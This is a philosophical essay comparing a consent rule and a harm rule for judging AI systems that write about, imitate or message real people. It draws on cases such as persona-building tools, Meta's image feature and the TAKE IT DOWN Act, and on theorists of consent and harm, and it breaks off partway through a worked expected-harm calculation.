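# Consent or harm: two rules for what AI systems may do with real people

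## The two rules and where they disagree

AI systems often produce text, images and speech about real, identifiable people. They also imitate these people and, once connected to email or messaging, act toward them. Usually someone else has requested this without the person's knowledge. Two principles for judging such acts recur in companies' policies, in statutes and in philosophy. Under one, whether an act is acceptable depends on whether the person agreed to it; under the other, it depends on whether anyone gets hurt. The two principles agree about the worst cases, such as sexual deepfakes made to humiliate someone, but disagree about less blatant ones.

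Suppose a user wants to practise a difficult conversation they have to have with a former colleague. They ask a language model to build a chat persona of her from her public posts, rehearse with it in private, and show the result to nobody. The colleague is never told, and she would object if she were.

Little of this is hypothetical. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that turns someone's chat logs, emails, work documents and screenshots into a package of instructions that an AI agent can load to work and talk somewhat like that person. If the imitation is wrong, the user types something like "he would not say that" and the tool stores the correction. By late May 2026 the project had about 18,500 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its public gallery listed 215 packages from 165 contributors. Zhou and colleagues treat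 such counts as a sign of how widely the packages circulate and do not claim that the packages reproduce anyone faithfully.

### Consent and harm

The colleague is the subject, meaning the real, identifiable person a model writes about, simulates or acts toward. The requester is the person or company that instructs the model.

The consent rule forbids an act involving a subject unless the subject has validly agreed to it. The harm rule forbids such an act only if it causes, or is likely enough to cause, demonstrable harm. Each rule is a complete test, so when a subject validly agrees to an act that does her enough harm, the consent rule permits the act and the harm rule forbids it.

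The consent rule deals with the persona at once. The colleague has not agreed, so the rule forbids it, and would forbid it even if she had no view on the matter. Her posts are public, but publishing a post is a different thing from agreeing to become someone's practice partner. (Whether conduct like posting can ever amount to agreement is part of the question of what makes consent valid.)

The harm rule needs more facts, such as whether she has lost money, work, a friend or her good name. In the story as told she has not, and something she never hears about cannot upset her, so the harm rule allows the persona. That verdict depends on a theory of harm, and someone who thinks that losing control of one's own likeness is already a harm will reject it. It also depends on the words "likely enough", because chat logs can leak and the rehearsal might spoil the real conversation. Young (2026), in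 *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, illustrates the second risk with an example from *Star Trek*, in which an engineer grows attached to a simulation of a scientist, then meets the real scientist and finds that she does not behave like it.

Both rules have backers who hold them in nearly pure form. In July 2026 Meta released an image tool that could put strangers into pictures, and the talent agency CAA responded that no third party should use anyone's name, likeness or voice "without clear, documented consent", according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Blum-Dumontet (2026), in *Consent, Not Nudity, Should Define Image-Based Abuse Laws*, wants platforms that receive a complaint about a picture to ask "was there consent?" instead of "is it explicit?". On the harm side, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described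 the company's move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to an approach "focused on preventing real-world harm" in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, also start from harm and proportionality. They treat permission to use someone's information as one of several supporting values, and its weight can vary between, say, medicine and entertainment.

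How far the consent rule reaches depends on what counts as an act involving a subject. People often rehearse hard conversations in their heads, and nobody thinks they need permission. Young defends a presumptive right not to be simulated, but accepts that it cannot be a right against being imagined. On Young's account, a simulation differs from imagination because it is an artefact outside the user's head and it answers back. But a friend who plays the part of a colleague is also outside the user's head and answers back, so those two features alone cannot distinguish the simulation from the friend. Anyone who wants to forbid the AI persona but allow the friend's role-play has to rely on the persona being an artefact.

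### Writing about, simulating, acting toward

The persona is a case of simulating. Models do two other things with real people, and the rules bear on each a little differently.

Writing about someone is the most ordinary thing AI systems do with real people. For example, a tenant might ask a model to draft a blog post about a landlord's record of repairs. The post would refer to the landlord in the third person, and any harm to him would come through the people who read it. Applied strictly, the consent rule would let him veto the post, which is why most people who favour the rule also want exceptions.

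Simulating a person means producing words that are presented as theirs, or at least written in their manner. Grammarly, the writing-software company, sold an "expert review" feature that gave paying users AI feedback "inspired" by named academics and authors, some of them dead. None of them appears to have given permission. The company has withdrawn the feature and faces a class action, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

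A model acts toward a subject when what it does reaches that person directly. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa et al., 2026) describes a plugin, released by OpenAI in August 2026, that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. If ChatGPT texts the user's sister to cancel dinner, the sister is the subject. She at least receives a message she can reply to, unlike the landlord and the colleague.

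### Requester, model and subject

Most familiar thinking about consent involves two parties, such as a surgeon who wants to operate and a patient the surgeon can ask. Here there are three: the requester, the model, and the subject, who is not in the conversation. The model usually cannot reach her, cannot check that the posts the requester pasted are hers, and has only the requester's word for what she would want. The requester could ask her but may have a decent reason not to. In the running example, asking the colleague to approve a rehearsal would more or less start the conversation that the requester is rehearsing for.

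Both rules are hard to apply because she is not part of the conversation. Applying the consent rule means deciding how much evidence of agreement to require, since the requester can easily type "she said yes" whether or not she did. The harm rule depends on a forecast of what the requester will do after the chat ends, and the model normally gets no feedback on whether that forecast was right.

The model also cannot solve the problem by asking the persona for consent. Zhou and colleagues say that their packages are not "consent proxies" and call for the explicit participation of the people concerned in any real deployment. Yet the consent they mention for the workplace setting is "organizational", which suggests the employer's. An employer can authorise the use of its own files, but this does not mean the colleague has agreed to be imitated.

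A system may also have subjects besides the obvious one. Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of personal messages to build a system that imitates the lead author in text chats, with that author's full participation. They count 2,949 other people in the archive, including friends, colleagues and partners, who had not explicitly consented, so the project satisfied the consent rule only for the lead author. The team removed identifying details, let the model look messages up without training on them, and planned to destroy the data at the end of the study.

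They propose leaving the question of consent to a party that can reach the absent person. A messaging platform could notify the other people in a conversation, respect a refusal and withdraw access later. The August plugin bypasses any such arrangement because it works from a copy of the messages on the user's own machine. The user's correspondents are not notified and cannot opt out.

### The four cases

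A use of AI may or may not have the person's consent, and it may or may not cause harm, which gives four kinds of case. Three of the examples below are real or close to it. According to China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, a gaming media company in Shandong, in eastern China, kept an AI clone of an employee who had resigned, with his agreement. The clone could answer routine questions, organise spreadsheets and send calendar invitations. The second example comes from Blum-Dumontet, whose organisation Chayn supports survivors of gender-based violence. She cites a screenshot of a fabricated chat as an image without nudity that can end a marriage or a career. The third is the colleague's persona. The fourth is a hypothetical version of the Shandong case in which the employee agrees to the clone while still on the staff, then loses his job because the clone does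 enough of it.

| | No harm to the subject | Harm to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject has agreed** | The clone of the employee who had already left. Both rules allow it. | The clone that costs its subject his job. THE RULES DISAGREE: the consent rule allows it, the harm rule forbids it. |
| **Subject has not agreed** | The colleague's persona. THE RULES DISAGREE: the consent rule forbids it, the harm rule allows it. | The fabricated chat that ends a marriage. Both rules forbid it. |

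The consent rule is stricter than the harm rule about the persona, but less strict about the clone that takes a job.

Young describes an even simpler version of the persona case, in which someone builds a highly specific simulation of another person, talks to it once in private and deletes it immediately, and the other person never finds out. Young grants that there is little basis for claiming substantial harm, but holds that the simulation may still have infringed, if only weakly, the simulated person's authority over the use of her identity. The harm rule does not cover that kind of infringement.

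A case can also move across the grid after the model has acted. Suppose the user posts the transcript of the rehearsal, and the colleague's new employer takes it for something she wrote. The persona now belongs with the fabricated chat. The consent rule forbade it from the start, but the harm rule may have allowed it, because the model could only judge what was likely at the time. Anyone applying a rule that depends on consequences will sometimes predict them wrongly, so this counts against the harm rule less than it may seem to. But under that rule, a model deciding beforehand and a court looking back can reach different answers.

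The grid leaves out harm to people other than the subject. A man may agree to a clone of his voice that is then used to deceive his bank. The consent rule would allow the clone because he agreed to it, while the harm rule would count the bank's loss.

### Combining the rules

The consent rule and the harm rule disagree when a person consents but is harmed, and when a person doesn't consent but isn't harmed. A rule that considers only consent and harm, and follows these two rules where they agree, can settle the disputed cases in exactly four ways. It can match the consent rule, match the harm rule, allow both cases, or forbid both.

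A both-grounds prohibition forbids an act only if it lacks consent and also does harm, so it permits the persona and the clone that takes a job, and forbids only the fabricated chat. An either-ground prohibition forbids an act if it lacks consent or does harm, so it permits only the first Shandong clone of the four examples.

Two further designs depend on something besides consent and harm. An opt-out rule allows an act until the subject objects. Unlike the consent rule, it treats silence differently from refusal. A tiered rule requires consent for listed kinds of act and applies a harm test to the rest, so its result also depends on the kind of act.

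| | Agreed, no harm | Agreed, harm | Not agreed, no harm | Not agreed, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | allows | allows | forbids | forbids |
| Harm rule | allows | forbids | allows | forbids |
| Both-grounds prohibition | allows | allows | allows | forbids |
| Either-ground prohibition | allows | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Opt-out rule | allows, until she changes her mind | allows, until she changes her mind | allows, until she objects | allows, until she objects |
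| Tiered rule, listed act | allows | allows | forbids | forbids |
| Tiered rule, any other act | allows | forbids | allows | forbids |

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) comes very close to a both-grounds prohibition. Publishing a sexual "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult is an offence under the Act only if the adult did not consent and the publication either causes harm or is intended to. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count. The offence excludes forgeries that show anything the person voluntarily exposed in public or commercially, or anything of public concern. It is a little wider than a pure both-grounds prohibition because it also covers non-consensual forgeries that were meant to cause harm but did not.

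By contrast, medical research ordinarily works like an either-ground prohibition. Researchers may not run a dangerous trial even if participants have signed consent forms, and they need those forms even if the trial is safe.

The opt-out rule allows the persona even though the colleague would object, because she does not know about it and so has not opted out. On its own, the rule would also allow the fabricated chat until the victim found out and complained, which is perhaps why companies tend to add a harm test. Meta's July tool let a user tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated image. Axios reported that account holders had to opt out if they minded, and that nobody told them when someone used their likeness. Meta said the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. It dropped the feature within days, as Bueno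 Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. OpenAI had combined an opt-out with a harm test the year before. Jang explains that the company did not want to decide who was important enough to need protection, so it offered an opt-out list to anyone its models could depict.

The result of a tiered rule depends almost entirely on which uses are on the list that requires consent. Denmark's amendment to its copyright law, not yet in force when Blum-Dumontet described it in July 2026, is roughly a tiered rule. It requires a person's consent for realistic AI imitations of their appearance or voice. Parody, satire and social criticism are exempt, unless the imitation amounts to misinformation that can cause someone serious harm. The colleague's persona is only text, so a list like Denmark's would not cover it, and it would pass the harm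 test. If the list included "chat personas of private individuals", the tiered rule would forbid it.

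## What valid consent requires

How much the consent rule forbids depends on what counts as valid agreement. People sometimes say yes because their boss is waiting for an answer, or click "accept" without reading the terms.

### What consent does

Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compares consenting to promising. People create obligations for themselves by promising and rights for others by consenting. The "magic" is that consent can change an act's moral status even when the act itself stays the same. Someone who walks through a front door is a trespasser or a dinner guest depending on whether the owner agreed. Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, lists several such pairs, including one in which consent turns the commercial appropriation of someone's name and likeness into biography.

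An act requires a person's consent only if it would wrong her without it. Nobody needs a stranger's consent to walk past her house, because walking past does not wrong her. A theory of consent therefore cannot show that imitating a former colleague with a chat persona wrongs that colleague, and anyone who defends the consent rule needs a separate argument for that.

Consent also removes only the wrong to the person who gives it. On Dempsey's account, valid consent permits the other party to set aside certain reasons against the act, so the act no longer wrongs the person who consented. A bank defrauded with a cloned voice is still wronged, even if the voice's owner agreed to the clone.

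### Competence, information, freedom and withdrawal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the standard medical requirement that the person be competent, informed and free to refuse. Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024) explains that European data protection law also requires consent to be specific and lets people withdraw it.

Competence is the capacity to make the decision. Hurd lists youth and insanity among the things that can keep an apparent agreement from having moral force. A twelve-year-old who agrees to let a classmate clone her voice is probably too young for her agreement to count. People who have died or lost their faculties cannot agree to anything new, although some leave instructions. A message saying "she's fine with it" gives a model no evidence about whether the person is competent to agree.

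There is less agreement on how much the subject has to know. The encyclopedia gives three legal standards for doctors: tell patients what professionals usually tell them, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant. The first standard gives little guidance on AI clones, because the trade is too new to have many usual practices. Under the second, a reasonable employee would want to know who can talk to her clone, whether it can send messages, and whether it will keep running after she leaves. Under the third, a particular employee may need to know more. Someone hiding from a violent ex-partner, for example, will want to know whether the clone mentions which office she works in.

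Nobody can foresee everything that people might do with a replica. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than twenty-five years, admits to not knowing enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell. But patients can give informed consent to an experimental drug even though researchers have not yet discovered all its side effects. By the same reasoning, someone can agree to a new kind of replica whose risks nobody knows yet. This reasoning does not apply if the company knows the risks and doesn't disclose them.

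A mistake about the act itself is more serious. Hurd discusses an 1891 Massachusetts case in which a woman in a line of newly arrived immigrants held out her arm without realising that a doctor was about to vaccinate her. Hurd thinks the doctor wronged her but had an excuse, because he had no good reason to doubt that she was willing. Similarly, if a requester lies convincingly about the subject's agreement, the model's developer may have an excuse, but the subject still has not consented.

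Consent also has to be free. In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty argues that consent given because someone has attached a penalty to refusal is invalid, unless some other factor makes it valid. The threat can be unspoken. Medical ethicists usually hold that when a doctor asks her own patient to join her study, the patient's agreement is invalid if the patient has good reason to fear worse care after refusing. Employees are in much the same position, and Solove reports that their consent to an employer's demands for data is rarely valid under European data protection law.

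The hypothetical employee who loses his job to his clone may have agreed to it because he would have lost the job sooner by refusing. If so, his consent was invalid, and the consent rule forbids the clone just as the harm rule does. The two rules give different results in his case only if he could safely have refused. The real employee in Shandong had already resigned, which makes his agreement easier to trust.

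The power to withdraw matters most for acts that continue. A biopsy is soon over, but a clone can run for years. The encyclopedia entry *Consent (Civil Law)* cites the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, under which people may withdraw consent at any time, even during preparations for surgery. Solove regards this power as a backstop for people who agreed without much thought. If the subject of a clone withdraws consent, an employer can switch off a clone that runs on its own servers. But if the clone is a package of instructions in a public gallery, strangers may hold copies that the subject can't reach. Someone who grants an irrevocable licence gives up the power to withdraw from the start.

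### A photograph from 2015

The last requirement is specificity. People consent to an act under some description, and descriptions leave things out. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue that consent cannot be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. So there will always be acts the person did not mention that her words may or may not cover.

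Suppose a shop assistant posed for her employer's website in 2015 and signed a form allowing the company to use the photograph in its advertising. In 2026 the company uses an AI model to turn the photograph into a talking replica of her that greets customers online. She was an adult when she signed, nobody pressured her, and she knew what companies did with advertising photographs. The only doubt is whether her consent covers the replica.

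An obvious answer is that people consent to whatever they intend to permit, and in 2015 she had nothing like the replica in mind. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, rejects that test, partly because intentions can rest on mistakes that the other person cannot see. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates this with a host who tells a guest to bring her dog. The host is picturing a golden retriever, and the dog is a Labrador. Intuitively, the host has agreed to the Labrador. Dougherty therefore looks at the evidence of what someone intended. An act falls within the scope of her consent if and only if:

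1. she has given consent and has not since revoked it;
2. the reliable evidence now available gives enough support to the view that she intends her agreement to cover this act; and
3. the evidence would still give enough support after the other party had made the enquiries they have a duty to make.

Evidence is reliable, in Dougherty's sense, only if both parties must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret her.

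The replica fails this test. In 2015, permission to use a photograph in advertising covered printing it, cropping it and putting it online. A talking replica also needs a voice and a script, and she supplied neither. Woodard notes that on Dougherty's account, the amount of evidence required depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be. The company could prevent a misunderstanding here by calling her to ask.

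A broader form might have allowed "any use in any medium, now known or later invented". That would cover showing the picture on a device that did not exist in 2015, but it would still be permission to show a picture. Unlike a clause about synthetic versions of her face and voice, it does not suggest that she meant to let the company choose her words.

Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that Dougherty conflates whether someone has consented with whether others have checked properly. Suppose the user in the running example messages the colleague, "OK if I use your old posts to practise our talk?", and she replies with a thumbs-up. She may have understood that the user meant a chat persona, or thought the user would just reread the posts. Under Dougherty's principle, her consent doesn't cover the persona until the user checks, even if she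 understood perfectly. On Ichikawa's view, if she understood, she consented, and a user who goes ahead without checking is careless about her rights but does not violate them. The disagreement makes little difference to a developer writing rules for a model, since the user should ask again on both views. It matters more when someone later has to judge how badly the user behaved.

Woodard's complaint is more practical. People applying the principle have to weigh conventions, personal history, personality and the effort of investigating, and the two sides will often weigh them differently. A model has even less information, because it usually gets only one side's account.

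### Silence and guesses

Silence occasionally counts as consent. A patient who sees a nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest has agreed to the injection, because by convention silence means yes in that situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this tacit consent as actual consent. But silence is consent only if the person knows there is something to object to. The colleague's silence about a persona she has never heard of is therefore not tacit consent, and neither was Instagram users' silence about Meta's July image tool. Solove similarly argues that failing to opt out shows only inertia and inattention.

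Presumed consent can mean a guess that a person actually agreed, or a guess that she would have agreed if she had been able to answer. Some organ donation policies treat everyone who did not object while alive as a donor. The justification can hardly be a guess that all these people agreed, since many never considered it. It might be a guess that most would have agreed, or it might be only the benefit to the recipients, which does not involve consent.

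Hypothetical consent is a guess that someone would have agreed. Doctors rely on it when they give an unconscious accident victim a blood transfusion. Following the legal scholar Peter Westen, Hurd explains that the law imputes consent in such cases because nobody gave any. This makes sense for the accident victim, who cannot answer and may die before she can. But the colleague could answer an email, and she would say no anyway. Better predictions would not replace asking either. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical case in which patients refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. Many people think doctors should still respect the refusal.

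### Is publishing a post consent to imitation?

The colleague did deliberately publish her posts. For Dougherty, consent is behaviour that expresses someone's will about how another person acts, by either directing or permitting the action. Publishing a post plausibly permits people to read it and, by custom, to quote it, link to it and argue with it. It permits imitation only if the evidence indicates that she intended that too, which it does not for an ordinary post about a conference or an office move. A novelist who invites readers to write in her style has given much better evidence.

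Even if everyone knows what AI systems do with public text, the colleague can keep posting without accepting that other people's habit of building personas is evidence of what *she* meant. If it were, enough people ignoring a refusal would turn it into agreement. The opposing argument, that anyone who keeps posting accepts the practice, resembles what Westen calls constructive consent in sport. A hockey player who steps onto the ice counts as consenting to cross-checking, although it is a foul, because everybody knows it happens. The argument is stronger for a forum whose members openly build personas of one another.

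Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is an attitude and requires no communication or other behaviour. On their view, if the colleague privately welcomes being imitated, she has consented. This view is of little use to a model, which cannot see her attitude and has to go by what she has said and done.

### Authority over a persona

None of this shows that anyone needs the colleague's consent. The argument that they do runs as follows:

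1. A person has authority over her persona, meaning her name, face, voice and characteristic manner. Others may use it only with her permission.
2. Simulating her uses her persona.
3. So others may simulate her only with her permission.

The argument supports the consent rule because no part of it involves harm. Its conclusion follows from its premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

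American law already recognises something like a person's authority over their name and likeness. In most states, people can sue someone who appropriates either for his own advantage. Takhshid (2024) argues in *Data as Likeness* that this protection should extend to personal data, as part of a person's "digital persona". But legal protection for something does not explain why people have authority over it.

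Some philosophers start from self-ownership, the idea that people own themselves and so others need their permission to use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a doubt about this argument in medicine, which also applies here: if owning oneself just means having the final say, self-ownership restates the claim that needs support. Personal integrity may be a better basis. On this view, some things are so close to a person that interfering with them interferes with her, and closeness comes in degrees. The philosopher Judith Thomson observes that touching a person's shoes against her will is a small transgression even when she is not wearing them, though a smaller one than touching her body. A person's face and voice are surely closer to her than her shoes, but it is harder to say whether the way she writes emails is.

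The main objection to the argument is that nobody owns what other people think and say about them. The user knows how the colleague talks from working with her, and that knowledge belongs to the user as much as to her. Journalists and novelists routinely use real people's names and characters without permission. Even Hurd's example of biography is awkward for the argument, because biographers publish without their subjects' permission and most people think that is acceptable. If people had authority over all of this, the landlord could also veto the tenant's blog post.

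Defenders of the consent rule can answer that imitating someone is different from describing her, because a description is in the describer's own voice. When the tenant writes that the landlord ignored a leak, readers know whose claim it is, and the landlord can dispute it. An imitation presents words as if they came from the subject, so she no longer decides what she appears to say. On this view, people have authority over who speaks as them but not over what others say about them.

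That reply deals with the landlord and explains what is wrong with making the shop assistant's replica greet customers. It works less well for the private rehearsal, where the user knows that the software made the words up and nobody else sees them. The line between describing someone and imitating her is also thin. If the user asks how the colleague would probably react, the model will describe her and perhaps suggest a sentence she might say. If the user asks the model to answer as her, it may produce the same sentence. It is hard to believe that only the second request wrongs her. So the reply is strongest when an imitation reaches other people and weakest in the private case, where the consent rule and the harm rule disagree.

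### Consent at scale

Even where consent is the right test, valid consent may be impossible to obtain from large numbers of people. Solove argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. A 2008 study he cites estimated that the average privacy notice was 2,514 words long and that reading such notices would take about 201 hours a year. Another researcher found that making people click "I agree" next to the terms raised readership by only 1%. In one experiment, simplifying the notices had essentially no effect on comprehension. Short notices also leave out much of what people need to know. Asking more often backfires, because people start clicking to make the requests go away, as they do with cookie banners.

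Solove writes about people who deal with companies directly. Often nobody asks the people whom AI systems imitate, so they have not given even fictional consent. A user who wants to imitate one colleague has only one person to ask, but the problem of scale returns for systems with many subjects. Wellyanto and colleagues, for example, would have had to explain their system to everyone in the lead author's message archive.

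Manson and O'Neill faced a similar problem in medicine, and Testing Treatments' *Rethinking informed consent* quotes their hope that the "juggernaut of informed consent requirements" will shrink. Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a waiver, a communication that sets aside particular obligations, prohibitions or rights and leaves the others in force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that patients need not hear about every risk in advance, as long as they can easily get the information if they suspect abuse. An employee could waive the ban on imitating her so that a clone can answer clients' routine questions until the end of the year. She would not have to foresee every question, and the ban on deceiving the clients would still apply. The encyclopedia points out that if consent exists mainly to prevent abuse, as on this approach, it is hard to see why an honest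 doctor should explain again when a patient has plainly misunderstood.

Solove would keep consent but give it less power, because without it the state would have to decide which uses of data people may accept, and some people want to trade their data for a discount. He would have the law recognise "murky consent" as a weak licence that comes with four duties. Companies would have to use stricter methods of obtaining consent as the risk rises, respect people's reasonable expectations, put people's interests before their own, and avoid unreasonable risk. A company that slipped an unexpected use such as AI training into its privacy notice would breach the duty to respect expectations, however many people clicked "accept", and so would the company with the 2015 photograph.

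Under Solove's proposal, the duty to avoid unreasonable risk makes harm part of the test for valid consent. A company that relies on consent needs both some form of agreement and an acceptable level of risk. This is close to an either-ground prohibition, which bars a use if it lacks consent or causes harm. Since murky consent is easy to obtain, most of the restriction on companies would come from the limits on risk and unexpected uses.

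## What counts as harm, and who must show it

The harm rule, like a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, means little without a definition of harm. Most discussions start from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may force people to act against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Society may not force them merely for their own good, or because everyone else thinks it would be wise or right for them to act differently. The principle covers the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties.

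Mill writes of harm, hurt, damage and injury without defining any one of them as the standard. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defines harm, for the purposes of the harm principle, as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. He explains in *Harm and Self-Interest* that people have an interest, or stake, in whatever they stand to gain or lose by, such as their health, their savings or a book they have spent years writing. Wanting something, even badly, does not give a person a stake in it. A football fan who has placed no bet may long for a win, but a defeat only disappoints him. By the same reasoning, the colleague's dislike of being imitated does not show that the persona harms her. To harm her, the persona has to damage something she has a stake in, such as her job or her good name.

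If only "wrongful" harm counts, consent matters again, since valid consent usually removes the wrong. Mill likewise leaves people free to do what affects others if those others give their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". On this version, the employee who freely agreed to the clone that took his job has no complaint. The harm principle then works like a both-grounds prohibition, which is less strict than the harm rule because it forbids only acts that are both harmful and done without consent.

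### Worse off than otherwise

On the simpler counterfactual account, which leaves out wrongfulness, an event harms someone if and only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Feinberg used a similar comparison to decide whether an interest has been set back, as Citron and Solove note in *Privacy Harms* (2022). His account and the counterfactual one differ mainly over losses that wrong nobody.

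If the tenant's blog post about the landlord is accurate and prospective tenants go elsewhere, the post harms him on the counterfactual account, because he is worse off than he would have been without it. It does not harm him on Feinberg's definition, because he has no right to tenants who would go elsewhere if they knew the truth. If the model invents a leak, the post harms him on both accounts.

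Feinberg's definition gives the better answer about the landlord, but to apply it we must already know what is wrongful. If imitating someone without permission is a wrong, any resulting loss is a harm, but otherwise some of those losses are just bad luck. So people who disagree about the consent rule will also disagree about whether some losses are harms.

Klocksiem (2022) discusses another objection to the counterfactual account, that Robin is worse off when Batman does not give him a set of golf clubs, although Batman has not harmed him. Similarly, a researcher may be worse off because a model left her off a list of possible conference speakers. Klocksiem argues that the account can survive such examples.

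Defining harm as making someone worse off than he would otherwise have been also has trouble with duplicated acts. Suppose two users separately post the same fabricated chat, and either post alone would have ended a man's marriage. The first post did not make him worse off by this definition, because the second would have ended the marriage anyway, and the same reasoning excuses the second. A developer who argues that users could have got the same output from a competitor is relying on this kind of comparison. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) defends a causal account, on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off. That account at least allows the post that actually broke up the marriage to count as a harm.

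### The harms people claim

Citron and Solove divide privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, made an early attempt at a similar list for AI images of real people. Their seven categories include sexual harms, security harms such as blackmail, and "illocutionary" harms, in which a fake forces someone to deny something publicly. They compiled the list mainly from research on older deepfakes and left open whether the harms occur online.

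Their most useful finding for the harm rule is that most of these harms arise only when someone distributes the image, because the person who generated it knows it is fake. The main exceptions are sexual images and images of child abuse, which they think can do harm as soon as someone makes them.

A strict reader of the harm rule will count only losses that can be described without mentioning the missing consent. Reputational harm easily meets this test. In *Perkins v. LinkedIn*, which Citron and Solove discuss, LinkedIn had repeatedly emailed its users' contacts invitations that seemed to come from the users. The court accepted that this could damage the users' reputations, because the contacts might blame them for the repeated emails. An AI agent that sends messages in someone's name could damage that person's reputation in the same way.

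Financial harm also counts, but someone can profit from using a person's data or likeness without that person losing money. Some American Express cardholders sued the company for building marketing profiles from their spending, but an Illinois court held that it had not deprived any of them of whatever value their name had. By that reasoning, a voice actor loses money to a clone of her voice if the advertiser would otherwise have hired her, but not if it would have used a stock recording.

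Psychological harm is harder to classify. A woman who stops going out because a stalker has put her face and address in a fake advertisement has plainly suffered harm. But if irritation at being the subject of a poem also counted, anyone could block anything by being upset enough. Mill denies that taking offence at someone's opinion is on a par with that person's own feeling for it. Thwarting a desire is not enough for harm either. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out that if it were, an innocent Jew would harm a fanatical Nazi merely by staying alive. A strict reader will therefore count serious distress as harm, but not offence or disappointment.

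The most important dispute is over loss of control of personal data. Citron and Solove classify this loss as an autonomy harm and say it damages people's peace of mind and their ability to manage risk. They cite an English case from the 1840s in which a court stopped the publication of a catalogue describing Queen Victoria and Prince Albert's private family etchings. The etchings were not embarrassing, and the couple had shown them to friends.

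A strict reader can accept part of this, since lost peace of mind is psychological harm and a greater risk of fraud is a risk of financial harm. But if loss of control counts as harm *in itself*, every imitation without consent is harmful. The harm rule would then prohibit any imitation that lacks consent or causes some other harm. Holtug (2002) makes the general point in *The harm principle* that a principle that counts any negative effect as harm will not protect liberty.

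Some philosophers think the strict reader's idea of harm is too narrow. Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* quotes Joseph Raz's view that denying people what is due to them can harm them, even if they end up no worse off. If the colleague is due control over her likeness, the persona harms her. But the argument from authority over a persona also assumes she is due that control, and Raz's view gives someone who rejects that assumption no new reason to accept it.

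Other harms fall on groups. Image models can reproduce stereotypes about women or people from particular countries, and convincing fakes can make everyone trust genuine recordings less. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, lists damage to democracy among the harms of digital replicas. Someone who applies the harm rule strictly will count such effects if particular people lose something, such as a job or a fair hearing, but will not treat them as harm to the person in the picture.

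*Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) reports empirical findings that people experience privacy harms very differently from how legal typologies describe them. The strict list should therefore not be read as a description of what hurts people.

### What "demonstrable" adds

A model deciding whether to help cannot wait for proof of actual harm. Mill's wording, "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", also covers harm that has not happened yet, so evidence of a definite risk is enough. That evidence might be a user's remark that he wants to frighten his ex-wife, or data on how often people misuse a certain kind of persona. A mere possibility of harm does not qualify, since almost any text about a person could hurt them somehow.

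Even after the act, a court must decide whether a risk that has not yet led to anything counts as harm. American federal courts often require a concrete injury before they will hear a case. Citron and Solove think a clear risk should count, and they compare the opposite view to saying that cancer does no harm until it spreads. Requiring tangible harm also encourages people to sue over the wrong thing. When iPhone users sued over apps that took their data, one harm the court accepted was that the transmissions had drained their batteries.

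The burden of proof matters most when little is known, which is the normal situation for a model. Mill writes that "all restraint, qua restraint, is an evil", which suggests that whoever wants a restriction has to justify it. A model following this rule would help with the persona unless it had reason to expect harm. But in a dispute afterwards, the same rule would require the colleague to show harm, which she is badly placed to do. The user has the transcript and the developer may have the logs, while she may not know that the persona exists.

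Putting the burden on the requester would instead make the model refuse nearly everyone, including people with good reasons for asking, because a requester can't prove that nothing will go wrong.

Defamation law offers a compromise. As Citron and Solove explain, some false statements, such as that a person has a sexually transmitted disease, entitle the victim to damages without proof of loss. A harm rule could similarly presume harm from sexual images or fabricated confessions and require evidence of harm from everything else. Citron and Solove would go further and require proof of harm only from people seeking compensation, because they think harm is irrelevant when the aim is to deter a company or stop a continuing wrong. A subject could then have a replica taken down without showing that it had hurt her, so the harm rule would no longer apply to takedowns.

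### A thousand personas

Some invented numbers make the difference between the rules clearer. A thousand users ask a model for personas of people they know, none of whom has agreed. Ten users will use the persona to work out what frightens the person and then harass her, while the other 990 will only rehearse a conversation, and the model has no way to distinguish the two groups.

Let *b* be the benefit to each honest user, *h* the harm to each victim in the same units, and *p* the share of users who become harassers. The harassers' enjoyment counts for nothing. On average, helping does more good than harm when

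(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *h*, which is the same as *p* < *b* / (*b* + *h*).

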